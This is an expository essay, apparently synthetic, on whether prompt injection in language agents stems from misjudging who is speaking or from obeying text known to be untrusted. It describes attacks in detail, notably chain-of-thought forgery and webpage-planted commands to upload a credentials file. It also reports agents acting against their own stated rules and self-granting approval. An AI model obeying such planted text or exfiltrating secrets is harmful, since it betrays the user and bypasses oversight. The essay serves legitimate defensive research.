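# Is prompt injection a failure of perception or of authority in language agents?

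## Prompt injection and the two explanations of it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. An attacker with no authority over the software puts text where the model will read it, and the text gets the model to act on the attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker controls the user's message. In indirect injection, the text is in material the model reads during a task, such as an email, a document or a webpage, and the user may never see it.

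Indirect injection mainly concerns language agents. An agent is a model inside a program that lets it search the web, open files, run commands or send messages, and feeds the results back to it. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, note that agents both fetch untrusted material and have tools, which gives attackers more ways in and makes the consequences worse.

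Prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking but has a different target. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how people construct these attacks, defines a jailbreak as an attack on the model's own safety training, meant to get content the model would otherwise refuse to produce. An injection overrides the instructions of an application or a user. For example, making a shop's support bot recommend a competitor is an injection, even though the output isn't dangerous.

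The software developer Simon Willison was writing about prompt injection in 2022, when the usual target was a chat system. A year later, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described indirect injection against real applications in *Not what you've signed up for*. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google's measurement that malicious injections on the web rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and they list working exploits against Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot. In a May 2026 test with automated attacks, cited in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 failed 11% of the time and GPT-5.4 failed 25%. Newer models have since replaced both. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports the security researcher Ariel Fogel's view that a successful injection used to produce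 a bad answer, but against an agent it can set off a chain of real actions.

### One stream of tokens

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. All the information it uses comes from that sequence or from its weights, which were set during training.

In the running example here, a user asks an agent to summarize a webpage. The agent can also reach a folder that holds a file of passwords, and a stranger has planted a request in the page to upload that file to an outside server. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), the paper behind the essay just cited, uses a similar set-up.

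When the agent is ready to write its summary, its input contains, in order, the system prompt, in which the developer explains the agent's purpose and tools; the user's request; the model's own reasoning about how to do the job; its call to the browsing tool; and the page itself, perhaps hundreds of lines long, with the planted request in the middle. The model receives all of this as one string, although a chat window would show some of it in separate boxes and hide the rest.

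Role tags divide the string by assigning each stretch of text to a speaker: system, user, assistant (the model's replies), reasoning (its private working) or tool (whatever a program has returned). The provider's software inserts these special markers, and it normally converts anything a user types that looks like a tag into ordinary characters. The model is supposed to treat text under the user tag as a request to act on, text under the reasoning tag as its own working to build on, and text under the tool tag as outside material to use as information. Models come to depend on these tags. OpenAI warns in its documentation that its open-weight gpt-oss models will not work correctly without the expected tag format.

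Role tags did not begin as a security boundary. Ye and colleagues recount that in 2020 people typed speaker labels by hand to get GPT-3 to answer a question, because it might otherwise continue with another question. With ChatGPT in 2022, software began inserting the labels as tags. Developers added the tool tag to return the results of simple function calls, and it later came to carry everything an agent fetches.

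A tool tag is still only part of the string, and it discourages obedience only as far as the model has been trained to heed it. Conventional software can keep commands and data in separate places and refuse to execute the data. In a language model, as Damianakis and Psounis put it, any sequence of tokens in the input can in principle influence the next action. Whether training could ever make the tag reliable is an open question. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's site, says nobody knows whether a model that takes trusted commands and untrusted input through the same channel can be immune.

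### What the instruction hierarchy asks

The tags are meant to support the instruction hierarchy, under which system instructions outrank user instructions and models should treat tool output as information rather than as commands. Wallace and colleagues proposed training models on an explicit version of this hierarchy in 2024.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, states the rule as a procedure. The model first gathers all the instructions in the document and in the system, developer and user messages. Each instruction takes the authority level of the message that contains it. The model then discards any instruction that conflicts with a higher-level one or that a later message at the same level has replaced. It should also ignore instructions in tool output, quoted text and untrusted text, which have no authority unless a higher-level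 instruction delegates it to them.

OpenAI has since revised the document, publishing an updated version on 29 October 2026 with a notice titled *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version updates the chain of command for settling conflicts, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

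The rule is clear for the agent with the webpage. The user asked for a summary and delegated nothing to the page, so the agent should summarise it, might reasonably mention that it contains an odd request, and should leave the password file alone. The delegation clause makes other cases harder. If the user had asked the agent to follow the installation steps on the page, some of the page's instructions would carry authority delegated by the user, and the agent would have to work out which.

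### Two accounts of the same upload

Suppose the agent uploads the file. One explanation is a perception failure, in which the model misrepresents who the planted text comes from, or whether it is an instruction addressed to the model. The model then represents the request as something the user asked for. It may still rank speakers correctly, since a user is entitled to have their own file uploaded. Ye and colleagues defend this account under the name "role confusion", using probes that measure which role a model internally assigns to a piece of text.

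The other explanation is an authority failure. The model correctly represents the request as text from a webpage, but treats it as having authority it lacks. The model has no false premise, but its ranking of instruction sources by authority is missing or too weak to govern its next action. Dong and colleagues describe something close to this, which they call a knowledge–action gap. The models they studied carry an internal signal that an injection has arrived, but often act on the injection anyway.

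A human case on Schneier's site helps distinguish the two explanations. A telephone scammer who claimed to be a police officer talked fast-food managers into strip-searching their employees. The managers were wrong about who was calling. A manager who knew the caller was a stranger with no authority but complied anyway would have made a different mistake, one that training to spot impostors would not have prevented.

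The analogy has limits, because "perceive" and "register" are shorthand when applied to a language model. They refer to what researchers can read from the model's internal activity, or infer from how it behaves when they change that activity.

The two explanations also call for different repairs. Fixing a perception failure requires a model or input format that keeps speakers distinct internally, while fixing an authority failure requires training, or some control outside the model, that makes the agent act on that distinction. A third view is that the choice between the two explanations may be a poor one, because correctly labeling the source doesn't settle what the model should obey, as the installation example suggests.

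### Three things a model might perceive

"Recognising an injection" combines three separate judgements: who wrote the text, whether it is an instruction to the model, and whether someone is attempting an attack.

Text on an ordinary webpage can differ in who wrote it, whom it addresses and whether it is harmful. A line inviting visitors to join a mailing list is a directive from the site's owner, but it is addressed to human readers. A note asking AI tools to credit the site is addressed to the model and is harmless. A fake bank warning is hostile, but it targets the person at the screen. Only the planted upload request comes from an outsider, is addressed to the agent and is meant to cause harm. A model could judge any one of these properties correctly and still get another wrong.

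Address is the hardest of them to determine, because it depends on the task as well as the text. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives the example of an email in which someone asks when a company will release its next model. The question is content to report if the user wants new emails summarised, but if the user wants them answered, it is a request to reply with the date, which the system prompt may forbid.

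An agent can also resist an injection because the command looks hostile, without identifying where it came from. Ye and colleagues describe two ways for the agent to resist the planted request. It might identify the page as tool output and ignore any command in it, however phrased. Or it might refuse because a request for a secrets file resembles attacks from its training. The second agent would be suspicious of the same request from its real user, and would have no defence against an attack that looked unfamiliar. Both agents would score perfectly on a fixed set of well-known attacks, so that test would not show that the second agent had failed to identify the source.

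There is some evidence that models differ in which of these judgements they make. For each of eight models, Dong and colleagues trained a detector on the model's internal activity to recognise when an injection arrived. They then gave the model 128 statements about its situation, each paired with its opposite, and measured which of the pair it favoured. For Qwen3-8B, the statement that best accounted for the detector's readings was that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. For Qwen3.5-2B, it was that untrusted content was addressing the assistant directly, and for GPT-oss-20B, that a tool result appeared to contain malicious instructions. The general statement that a risk of prompt injection was present was not the best match for any of the eight. These matches are correlations, and the one for the 2B model was weak, so they are limited evidence of what each model perceives,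 but they are a reason not to treat "the model detects injections" as a single finding.

### From perceiving to acting

Between reading a page and uploading a file, a model also decides what to do and then carries out that decision. Kariyappa and Suh formally describe these stages. In the example, the model has to identify the relevant instructions (summarise this page; upload that file), decide that the user's request stands and the page's does not, and then produce output that summarises the page without uploading the file.

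The last step can fail on its own. A model may write in its reasoning that it should ignore the request in the page, then issue the upload command anyway. This is a realisation failure, in which the output contradicts a correct decision. Neither explanation covers it, because the model has correctly identified the request's source and ranked its authority.

The record of the agent's actions would show the same upload whether the model mistook the request for the user's, recognized that it wasn't but deferred to it anyway, or made the right decision but failed to carry it out. Ye and colleagues make this point about earlier experiments in which moving instructions from one role to another often left models' output unchanged. That would happen if a model could not tell the roles apart, or if it could but ignored the hierarchy. Resisting an injection is no more informative than failing to resist,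 because a model can resist in either of the two ways described above.

A model's written reasoning, where available, helps distinguish between the two explanations. If the model writes "the user also wants the file uploaded", that is evidence for misperception. But the reasoning is itself output and may omit whatever drove the action. Kariyappa and Suh rely on it for their diagnosis, but treat it as evidence rather than an infallible record of the computation. Researchers have therefore examined the models' internals.

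### The measuring tools

The basic measure of behaviour is the attack success rate, the share of injection attempts in which the model does what the injected text asks. If the agent uploads the file in 30 runs out of 200, the rate is 15%. The rate is hard to interpret unless we know which attacks were used. In two public attack competitions, according to Damianakis and Psounis, about 2% of distinct submissions achieved their objective. Yet Ye and colleagues cite human testers who succeeded close to 100% of the time against models with near-perfect scores on standard benchmarks. The testers used adaptive attacks, revising each attempt against the target until one worked, whereas a benchmark replays a fixed list.

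A linear probe reads a property off a model's internal state. As the model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

z = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b the constant and z the score. A standard formula converts z into a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers fit w and b on examples with known answers, then test the probe on new examples. Because the probe is so simple, success suggests that the activations already contained the information in an accessible form.

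What a probe measures depends on the labels used to fit it. Dong and colleagues labelled each turn of an agent's run by whether the latest tool result contained an injection, whether or not the model went on to obey it. Their probe, fitted to activations from just before the model produced its first word of response, therefore measures injection exposure. Ye and colleagues instead wrapped identical snippets of neutral web text in each of the role tags, so that their probe could learn only what difference the tag made. They used it to identify whose words the model takes a text to be. *BASIS* (2026), a defence built on similar probes, uses separate training labels for the presence of an injection and for a successful breach. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) asks whether signals that an injection is present track successful breaches at all.

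Probes can also detect something that merely accompanies the property of interest. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that probes trained in the usual way flagged the attacks but also flagged most of the matched clean conversations. Even a probe that detects exactly the right property shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

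Studies usually grade probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random positive case, such as a turn with an injection, than to a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks cases, but using the detector also requires a cut-off. Even with a good ranking, there can be many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 clean turns and 10 with injections. A cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of the clean turns produces 50 false alarms and at most 10 correct ones. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* therefore also reports how many attacks the detector catches when it wrongly flags 5% of clean conversations.

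Activation steering changes a model's activations instead of only reading them. The experimenter chooses a direction in activation space, such as the average difference between the model's activations on text under the user tag and on the same text under the tool tag, and adds some multiple of it to the activations during a run. If the agent's behaviour changes, the activations along that direction can affect what it does, which a probe alone cannot establish. Because a large enough push in almost any direction will disrupt a model, a convincing experiment compares the chosen direction with random ones of equal size and checks that the agent can still do its ordinary work.

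### What each explanation predicts

With these tools the two explanations give different forecasts for the agent and its webpage.

| Test | If the model misperceives the request | If the model perceives it correctly and defers |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for source | The request reads as the user's words, most strongly in attacks that succeed | The request reads as tool output, in successful attacks as well as failed ones |
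| Steering | Pushing the request's representation towards "tool output" prevents the upload | The same push changes little; a direction tied to deference, or to planning the next action, prevents it |
| Marking the page as untrusted | Marks help to the extent that they change the source the model represents | Marks add little, unless a rule about what marked text may do comes with them |
| Training on the hierarchy | Lasting gains require a sharper internal separation of roles | Gains can come with the representation of roles unchanged |
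| Asking the model who made the request | It names the user | It names the webpage, and still uploads the file in an ordinary run |

The forecast about probes applies only to probes that test what source the model assigns to text. A probe that accurately detects exposure to an injection does not refute the perception account, because a model could detect something suspicious and still represent the planted sentence as the user's. Both kinds of probe could succeed on the same model and the same page.

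Marking and training distinguish less clearly between the two explanations. Developers who mark untrusted text usually also tell the model what the marks mean, so an improvement could come from clearer perception or from a restated rule. Training that lowers the attack success rate may have taught the model to rank speakers, to tell them apart, or just to recognise the attacks in the training set. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to compare the model's activations before and after training and test it on kinds of attack that the training left out.

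Asking a model directly whether it sees a conflict between instructions may create the perception the question is meant to measure. Kariyappa and Suh gave Gemma-4-31B-IT a system instruction to answer only in English and later had the user ask for a reply in French. As the number of exchanges in between grew from one to eight, the share of replies that followed the system instruction fell from 61.7% to zero. In a separate check that asked only about the conflict, the model identified it almost every time. The model may have recognized the rule during the ordinary run but not followed it, which would be an authority failure. It could equally have lost track of the instruction during that run and found it again when asked about the conflict.

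## The case that models misjudge who is speaking

Ye and colleagues make the fullest argument for a perception failure in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (ICML 2026). They claim that a model identifies who is speaking mostly from how the text sounds, or from any statement in it about its source, and that the role tag has little effect. They also claim that if text passes for a trusted speaker's, the model gives it that speaker's authority.

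### A probe that can learn only the tag

To test this, the researchers needed to measure which speaker a model assigns to each piece of text. Training a linear probe on ordinary chats labelled by role would not be enough, because tag and style go together in those chats. Text under the user tag is usually a question or a request, and text under the reasoning tag reads like working notes. A probe could label every role correctly by recognising the style, without detecting the tags.

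Ye and colleagues therefore held the words constant. For each model, they took 250 passages of web text, such as an advertisement for a barbecue class, and wrapped every passage in each of five role tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They used random filler to even out the passages' positions, because in many models a reply follows a block of reasoning and so sits later in the input. They excluded the activations on the tags themselves, leaving only the effect of each tag on the words inside it.

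This probe extends the two-way version described earlier to several roles. For each role r it computes a score from the activations h, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

z_r = w_r · h + b_r

P(r | h) = exp(z_r) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

The sum in the second line runs over all the roles, so the probabilities add up to 1. The paper calls a token's probability for the user role its "Userness". "CoTness", from "chain of thought", is the probability for the reasoning role, and Systemness, Assistantness and Toolness follow the same pattern. A passage's score is the average over its tokens. If the planted request has a Userness of 80%, then according to a probe trained only on tags, the activations on its words resemble those of text under a user tag much more than those of text under any other tag.

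The researchers accepted a probe only if it could identify the tags on web text held back from training. It also had to identify the speakers in real, correctly tagged conversations, although its training data contained no conversations.

### When tag and style disagree

For their first demonstration, Ye and colleagues used a short conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. They ran the same text through the model three times: with its correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside user tags.

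| Text in the style of | Score | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning | CoTness | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| The model's replies | Assistantness | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| The user's questions | Userness | 74% | 75% | 82% |

With correct tags, the scores show that the probe works on real dialogue. The probe had learned only the effect of tags, yet removing them barely changed its readings. When the researchers labelled the model's reasoning as the user's words, the probe still scored it 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. They conclude that the model has no separate internal features for "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning". Tags and style shift the activations in the same direction, and style has the larger effect.

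One conversation on one model proves little, so the test was repeated with 200 real conversations on four open models. Each model wrote its own replies, so that the assistant text would be in that model's usual style. The conversations were then put inside tool tags, where a planted request that sounds like a user would appear.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
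|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

If tags determined who the models took to be speaking, the middle column would be close to zero and the last close to 100%. Text in the assistant's style was even harder to relabel, keeping 85–98% Assistantness inside tool tags. The pattern held from the early layers to the late ones, so the models did not seem to correct the mistake in later layers.

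### Text that imitates the model's reasoning

A model normally acts on its own reasoning without rechecking it, since reasoning that had to be redone would be useless. If it judges who is speaking by style, it should give the same trust to an outsider's text that sounds like its reasoning. Ye and colleagues tested this with an attack they call chain-of-thought forgery, which adds imitation reasoning in favour of complying.

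The researchers first tested forged reasoning on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark. These tests were jailbreaks, not injections in the sense used here, because the forged text was in the user's own message and the aim was to get forbidden content. They are still relevant because the attack works only if the model mistakes one speaker's text for another's. Six OpenAI models complied with 0–4% of the plain requests, and OpenAI's published figures for standard jailbreaks are in the same range. With forged reasoning, both gpt-oss models and o4-mini complied more than 80% of the time, and the GPT-5 models between 17% and 52%. The attack succeeded 74% to 92% of the time against three models from other developers.

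A second test was close to the running example. An agent with access to a credentials file had to summarise a Wikipedia page in which the researchers had planted a command to upload the file. The command alone succeeded 0–2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded 26% of the time. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to 56–70% on every model. In one transcript, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page, and the agent noted in its reasoning that uploading secrets was forbidden, but it then uploaded the file.

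To find out why the attack succeeds so often, the researchers changed one feature of the forged text at a time. They first replaced plausible justifications with absurd ones, such as that a request was acceptable because the user was wearing a green shirt. The absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time, and the plausible ones 63%. This suggests that the models treated the forged text as their own finished reasoning and so didn't re-examine it. If they had evaluated it as someone else's argument, the absurd justifications should have failed far more often.

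Next they kept the argument and removed the style, rewording each forgery in ordinary prose. Average success fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b they also removed elements of the style separately:

| Change to the forged text | CoTness | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Pronouns typical of the model's reasoning replaced | 75% | 58% |
| One characteristic two-word phrase replaced | 65% | 42% |
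| Clipped syntax turned into full sentences | 42% | 26% |
| All stylistic markers removed | 20% | 10% |

These two results are the best evidence for the perception account. If the model knew it was reading an outsider's case, the quality of the argument would matter, but it made almost no difference. Style made a very large difference, although it should be irrelevant to a model that relies on the tags to tell who is speaking.

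The second result is harder to interpret than the first because rewording a passage changes several things at once, perhaps including how confident it sounds. One of the paper's co-authors conceded this in a discussion of a replication by Mogford, a professional AI security tester, and said that the agent experiment described next was cleaner.

### Does confusion predict success?

If attacks work because the model misjudges who is speaking, the attacks that cause the most confusion about the speaker should succeed most often. Ye and colleagues tested this twice on gpt-oss-20b, each time using scores taken before the model began its response.

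The first check covered the 313 StrongREJECT forgeries and their reworded versions, 626 attempts in all. The forgeries averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning. The researchers suggest that the forgeries contain a higher density of the style's markers than genuine reasoning does. The reworded versions averaged 29% CoTness and read mostly, and correctly, as the user's words. When the researchers sorted all 626 attempts by CoTness, the success rate rose almost steadily, from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest.

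The second check used ordinary planted commands with no forged reasoning. Users don't write in a single style, so the researchers varied a cruder cue, the text around the command. They placed one fixed upload command in 212 framings. Some stated in plain text that the command came from the user or from a tool, and others gave no indication of a speaker. The researchers measured Userness only on the words of the command. Framings that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by Userness, so merely stating a source changed how the model represented the same words.

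Across 1,000 attempts with these framings, the agent uploaded the file 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. Framings that name the user might be better attacks for reasons unrelated to how the model represents the command, so the researchers fitted a regression that controlled for which speaker each framing named. An increase of ten percentage points in Userness was still associated with about 1.8 times the odds of an upload.

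This is what the perception account predicts for probes of source. Mogford reproduced the direction of the main results on the same model, but could not determine whether the measured confusion causes the model to obey.

Results from newer models also provide some support. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* adapted the role probes to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B and scored untrusted text for Systemness, where Ye and colleagues had used Userness. The scores separated successful attacks from harmless text with an AUROC of 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma, and failed attacks from harmless text with an AUROC of 0.63 and 0.76. So on both models the text in successful attacks looked more like a privileged speaker's than the text in failed attacks did, although the gap on Gemma was small.

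Similar mistakes happen without an attacker. In the essay that accompanies their paper, Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Anthropic's Claude writes something that sounds like a user's command, then treats it as a real one in later turns. An agent that does this can give itself permission for an action that a person was supposed to approve.

### Why early text looks like system text

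For the system role, the misleading cue was the text's position. A system prompt normally comes first, so nearly all the early text a model is trained on is system text.

Ye and colleagues separated the effect of tags from that of position by removing the tags from 200 conversations, shuffling the turns, and inserting a correctly tagged system prompt at the hundredth token. If the tag decided what counts as system text, Systemness should have jumped there, but in gpt-oss-20b it didn't. Untagged text at the start scored close to 100%, and the score then fell almost continuously. The real system prompt scored about 5%, much like the text just before it. The probe could not have learned this link to position from its training data, where every role appeared at the same positions, so the link must come from the model.

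This would explain two findings that had puzzled researchers. System prompts lose priority as they get longer, and moving an instruction between the system and user roles often changes nothing. On this reading, the model stops identifying the later part of a long system prompt as system text, and it does not detect that the moved instruction has changed roles.

The researchers also collected 160 cases in which a system instruction conflicted with a user instruction, and tried to predict which one the model would follow. The ratio of Systemness to Userness was a modest predictor, with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens and 0.52 for shuffled labels.

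The position result comes from one model, and the researchers note that developers train models on system prompts in very different ways. A system prompt in the middle of a scrambled conversation is also a strange input, which may partly explain its low score. This cue doesn't obviously help someone planting text in a webpage, because the page reaches the agent late in the conversation. The result is still a second example of a model judging who is speaking by something other than the tag.

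### Perceiving roles and memorising attacks

Ye and colleagues use these results to explain why models do well on fixed tests and badly against human attackers. An agent can resist a planted request because it identifies the page as tool output, which they call role perception, or because the request resembles attacks from its training, which they call attack memorisation. The distinction comes from earlier work by Wang and colleagues. Since tags have so little effect on their probes, Ye and colleagues conclude that today's defences are mostly memorisation.

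Those who hold that models misjudge who is speaking argue that memorising attacks can't protect an agent for long. The agent misses unfamiliar attacks, so its developer has to anticipate every new phrasing. It also treats its real user's requests with suspicion, which moves the decision about what is allowed from the user to the model.

Forged reasoning could also make agents harder to monitor. A model that cannot tell its own reasoning from an imitation can protect itself only by distrusting everything that sounds like reasoning, including its own. Its written reasoning would then be a poorer guide to its actions for the people who monitor it.

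Developments since the experiments partly fit this account. Ye and colleagues say in their essay that the leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning, which means the attack that best shows the confusion no longer works on many of the models people use. They think the models detect that a passage doesn't sound like their own reasoning, which would still be a judgement about style, but this is a conjecture because outsiders can't inspect the models' internals. The leading developers have also begun to test mainly against adaptive attacks, so the contrast between near-perfect benchmark scores and how easily human attackers succeed is weaker evidence than it was.

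A third possibility is that an agent refuses the upload because uploading a file has nothing to do with summarising a page, whoever asked for it. The agent could do this without identifying the source correctly or remembering similar attacks. Evidence that models read tags poorly is therefore not quite enough to show that they depend on memorised attacks.

### Separation as seen in behaviour

Egor Zverev and colleagues developed a way to measure, from models' outputs, how well they keep instructions apart from data. *ASIDE* (2025), a later paper from the same group, describes the procedure. The test uses 9,160 pairs, each made up of an instruction and the data it applies to. The tester adds an extra instruction, unrelated to the task, to either the instruction or the data, and compares the outputs. A model scores well if it follows the extra instruction when it appears in the instruction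 part and ignores it when it appears in the data.

For the perception account, this test has one clear advantage over a set of known attacks. The extra instruction is merely off-topic, so having learned to recognise hostile requests does not help a model.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) reports that Zverev and colleagues found no model with high separation between instructions and data among those they evaluated, and that neither better prompts nor fine-tuning improved it much. This result fits the view that models misjudge who is speaking, but it fits equally well with models knowing that the extra instruction is part of the data and following it anyway, because the measure is based only on outputs.

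### Can a shared channel ever be reliable?

Pant and colleagues argue that some confusion is unavoidable in any model that processes trusted and untrusted text together. Suppose an ideal observer sees one internal state of the model and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with the two equally likely. The observer's lowest possible error rate is

error = ½ (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of the two sets of states. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. At a distance of 0.9, even the ideal observer would be wrong 5% of the time, and the error reaches zero only when there is no overlap.

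At the model's input, overlap is certain, because a word such as "write" gets the same list of numbers whoever wrote it. Deeper in the model, overlap no longer follows, because each word's activations also reflect the words and tags around it, and this context could in principle keep the speakers apart. Pant and colleagues assume some overlap in those layers without deriving it. The formula also doesn't give the size of the error in any actual model. An error rate of one in a billion, which few developers would worry about, would satisfy the theorem.

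Another part of their proof is closer to the point about memorisation. A request can be reworded or re-encoded in endless ways, and training covers only a finite number of them. Correct behaviour on the versions a model has seen cannot guarantee correct behaviour on the rest unless something in the architecture enforces it, although training may still generalise well in practice.

They also compared Llama 3.1 8B's activations on 300 system prompts with its activations on 300 user messages, using a distance that is zero when two distributions match. The distance rose from 0.61 at the first layer to 0.91 at the eighth, then fell to 0.76 at the last layer measured. They interpret this as a partial separation that the model fails to maintain in the later layers, where it selects an action. But system prompts and user messages also differ in subject and style, and this comparison, unlike the role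 probes, did not hold the wording constant.

Pant and colleagues' most striking claim is that Llama 3.1, which its developer had trained heavily to resist attacks, has the same internal geometry as the less hardened Mistral 7B, but their published figures don't establish this. If true, it would mean that safety training changed the model's behaviour but not the underlying confusion, as Ye and colleagues suspect. Pant and colleagues give the distances between activations only for Llama. For both models they report the overlap in vocabulary, which differs: 82% of the tokens found in system prompts also occur in user messages for Mistral, and 66% for Llama. The models' behaviour also didn't differ as expected, since both refused all five attacks in the test.

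### What the role scores can miss

The role probes remain the main evidence that models misjudge who is speaking, but a high Userness score shows only that text looks like a user's along the directions the probe has learned. The model may still have the information that the text came from a tool.

Part of the difficulty is that the probe's probabilities across roles must add up to 1, so its output can't show that a passage both sounds like a user and carries a tool tag. The role with the stronger cue gets most of the probability. The main probes choose among five roles. The comparison of four models seems to have used only three, since the paper gives chance there as about 33%.

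The training method leaves a subtler gap, because the probe could report high Userness even when the activations still register the correct tag. Suppose two numbers in the activations respond to the tag, but only the first also responds to style. In the neutral web text used for training, style never varies, so both numbers are good guides to the tag and the probe will probably use both. If the probe is then applied to a planted request that sounds like a user, the style could push the first number so far towards "user" that the total comes out as high Userness, even though the second number still correctly registers a tool tag. Holding the words constant stops the probe from learning style as a clue, but not from relying on numbers that style can also change. To find out whether the second number exists, researchers would need to train a probe on text in which tags and styles vary independently.

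The published scores suggest that the tag still has some effect. In gpt-oss-20b, moving user-style text from user tags to tool tags lowered Userness from 99.7% to 87.6%, which is a drop in odds from about 330 to 1 to about 7 to 1. The tag therefore had a considerable effect, although style outweighed it. In Qwen3-30B-A3B the odds fell only from about 5 to 1 to about 3 to 1, so the tag does seem weak there. These figures are rough because they come from averages over many tokens.

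*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) supports the same caution about probes in general. It reports that probes trained on numbered text did much worse on the same text without the numbering, and it warns that such a failure does not show the information is missing. The role probes face a bigger change, because they are trained on web pages and then used on conversations and attacks. They still identify speakers there, which is good evidence that they measure something real. Their failure to register a tool tag is weaker evidence that the model has lost that information.

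A differently built probe does find a related distinction. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave models the same command in two settings, once with a request to carry it out and once with a request to summarise a note containing it. They trained a two-way probe to tell the settings apart, using 1,440 prompts for each model. Quotation marks might have revealed the setting, so in the strictest test they reversed the link between quotation marks and setting from training to evaluation. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.924 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 on Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier using only features such as length, position and punctuation scored 0.508, close to chance.

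So these models do carry information about whether a command is an instruction to them or material to work on. This doesn't contradict Ye and colleagues, because every prompt in Yu and colleagues' experiment was a user message, so the role tags never varied, and the wording of the request determined how to treat the command. Yu and colleagues also probed the last token before the model acts, where the probe may be detecting the user's request to execute or summarise. Dong and colleagues' exposure probes also read a single position just before the response, whereas the role probes score the planted words themselves. A model could represent the planted sentence as the user's while reading it and still have a usable signal, just before responding, that something in the page was not for it to obey.

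Ye and colleagues probed four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters and leave larger ones to future work. They also acknowledge that their method assumes roles correspond to directions in the activations. In defence of this assumption, they note that tags, style and plain statements about the source all change the same scores, and that the scores predict which attacks succeed. In their essay they add that every model they tested clearly separated user text from assistant text, but fewer clearly separated reasoning, and that gpt-oss-20b was unusually good at separating all the roles. They used that same model for the tomato conversation, the position result and both tests of whether confusion predicts attack success.

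## The case that models register an injection and obey it anyway

The main evidence for an authority failure is the knowledge–action gap that Dong and colleagues describe. They find that the internal signal of an injection is as clear in models that often obey injections as in models that almost never do.

### Labelling exposure instead of outcome

A detector trained to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones cannot test the authority account, under which a model may register the injection in both cases. This training also groups together attacks that failed for different reasons. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) distinguishes an agent that rejects an injected instruction as illegitimate from one that ignores it because it is irrelevant to the task.

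This is why Dong and colleagues labelled each turn by whether the agent had been exposed to an injection, regardless of what it did next. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work. Combining these four settings with four system prompts and six attacks gave 92 valid combinations. They planned 61,608 runs for each of seven models and fewer for the eighth. In AgentDojo, the agent sees the planted text only when it opens the item containing it, so in many runs it never saw an injection. Those runs supplied clean turns from the same settings.

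A probe trained this way might learn only the wording of particular attacks or features of a particular setting. The researchers therefore trained it on just eight combinations of two settings (Slack and office work), two attacks and two system prompts. Their strictest test used 16 combinations in which all three elements were new to the probe.

### How widely the signal appears

On that strict test, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.934 to 0.979 across eight models, ranging in size from Qwen3.5-2B (2 billion parameters) to Kimi-K3 (2.8 trillion). Random directions in the same activations averaged 0.46 to 0.59. For GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters), a probe trained on a single combination reached 0.944. A Qwen3-8B probe trained on English runs scored 0.940 on a Chinese translation of the benchmark. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers chose each model's best layer by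 its score on the strict test, but the signal usually extends over several neighbouring layers.

The probes also worked on attacks that had succeeded against the agent. They were tested on 500 runs each from Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B in which a second language model had repeatedly rewritten the planted text and the agent carried out the attacker's goal. Without retraining, the probes scored 0.999 and 0.992 on these runs. The rewriting targeted the agents, not the probes, so an attacker who tried to evade a probe might do better. Still, the signal was present in runs where the agent obeyed, which is the important result for the authority account.

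Comparing the eight models also suggests that carrying a readable signal of an injection is not enough to protect a model. Across all runs with an injection, attackers succeeded 24.1% of the time against Qwen3-8B and 0.4% of the time against GLM-5.2, even though the probe for Qwen3-8B scored higher (0.976 against 0.948).

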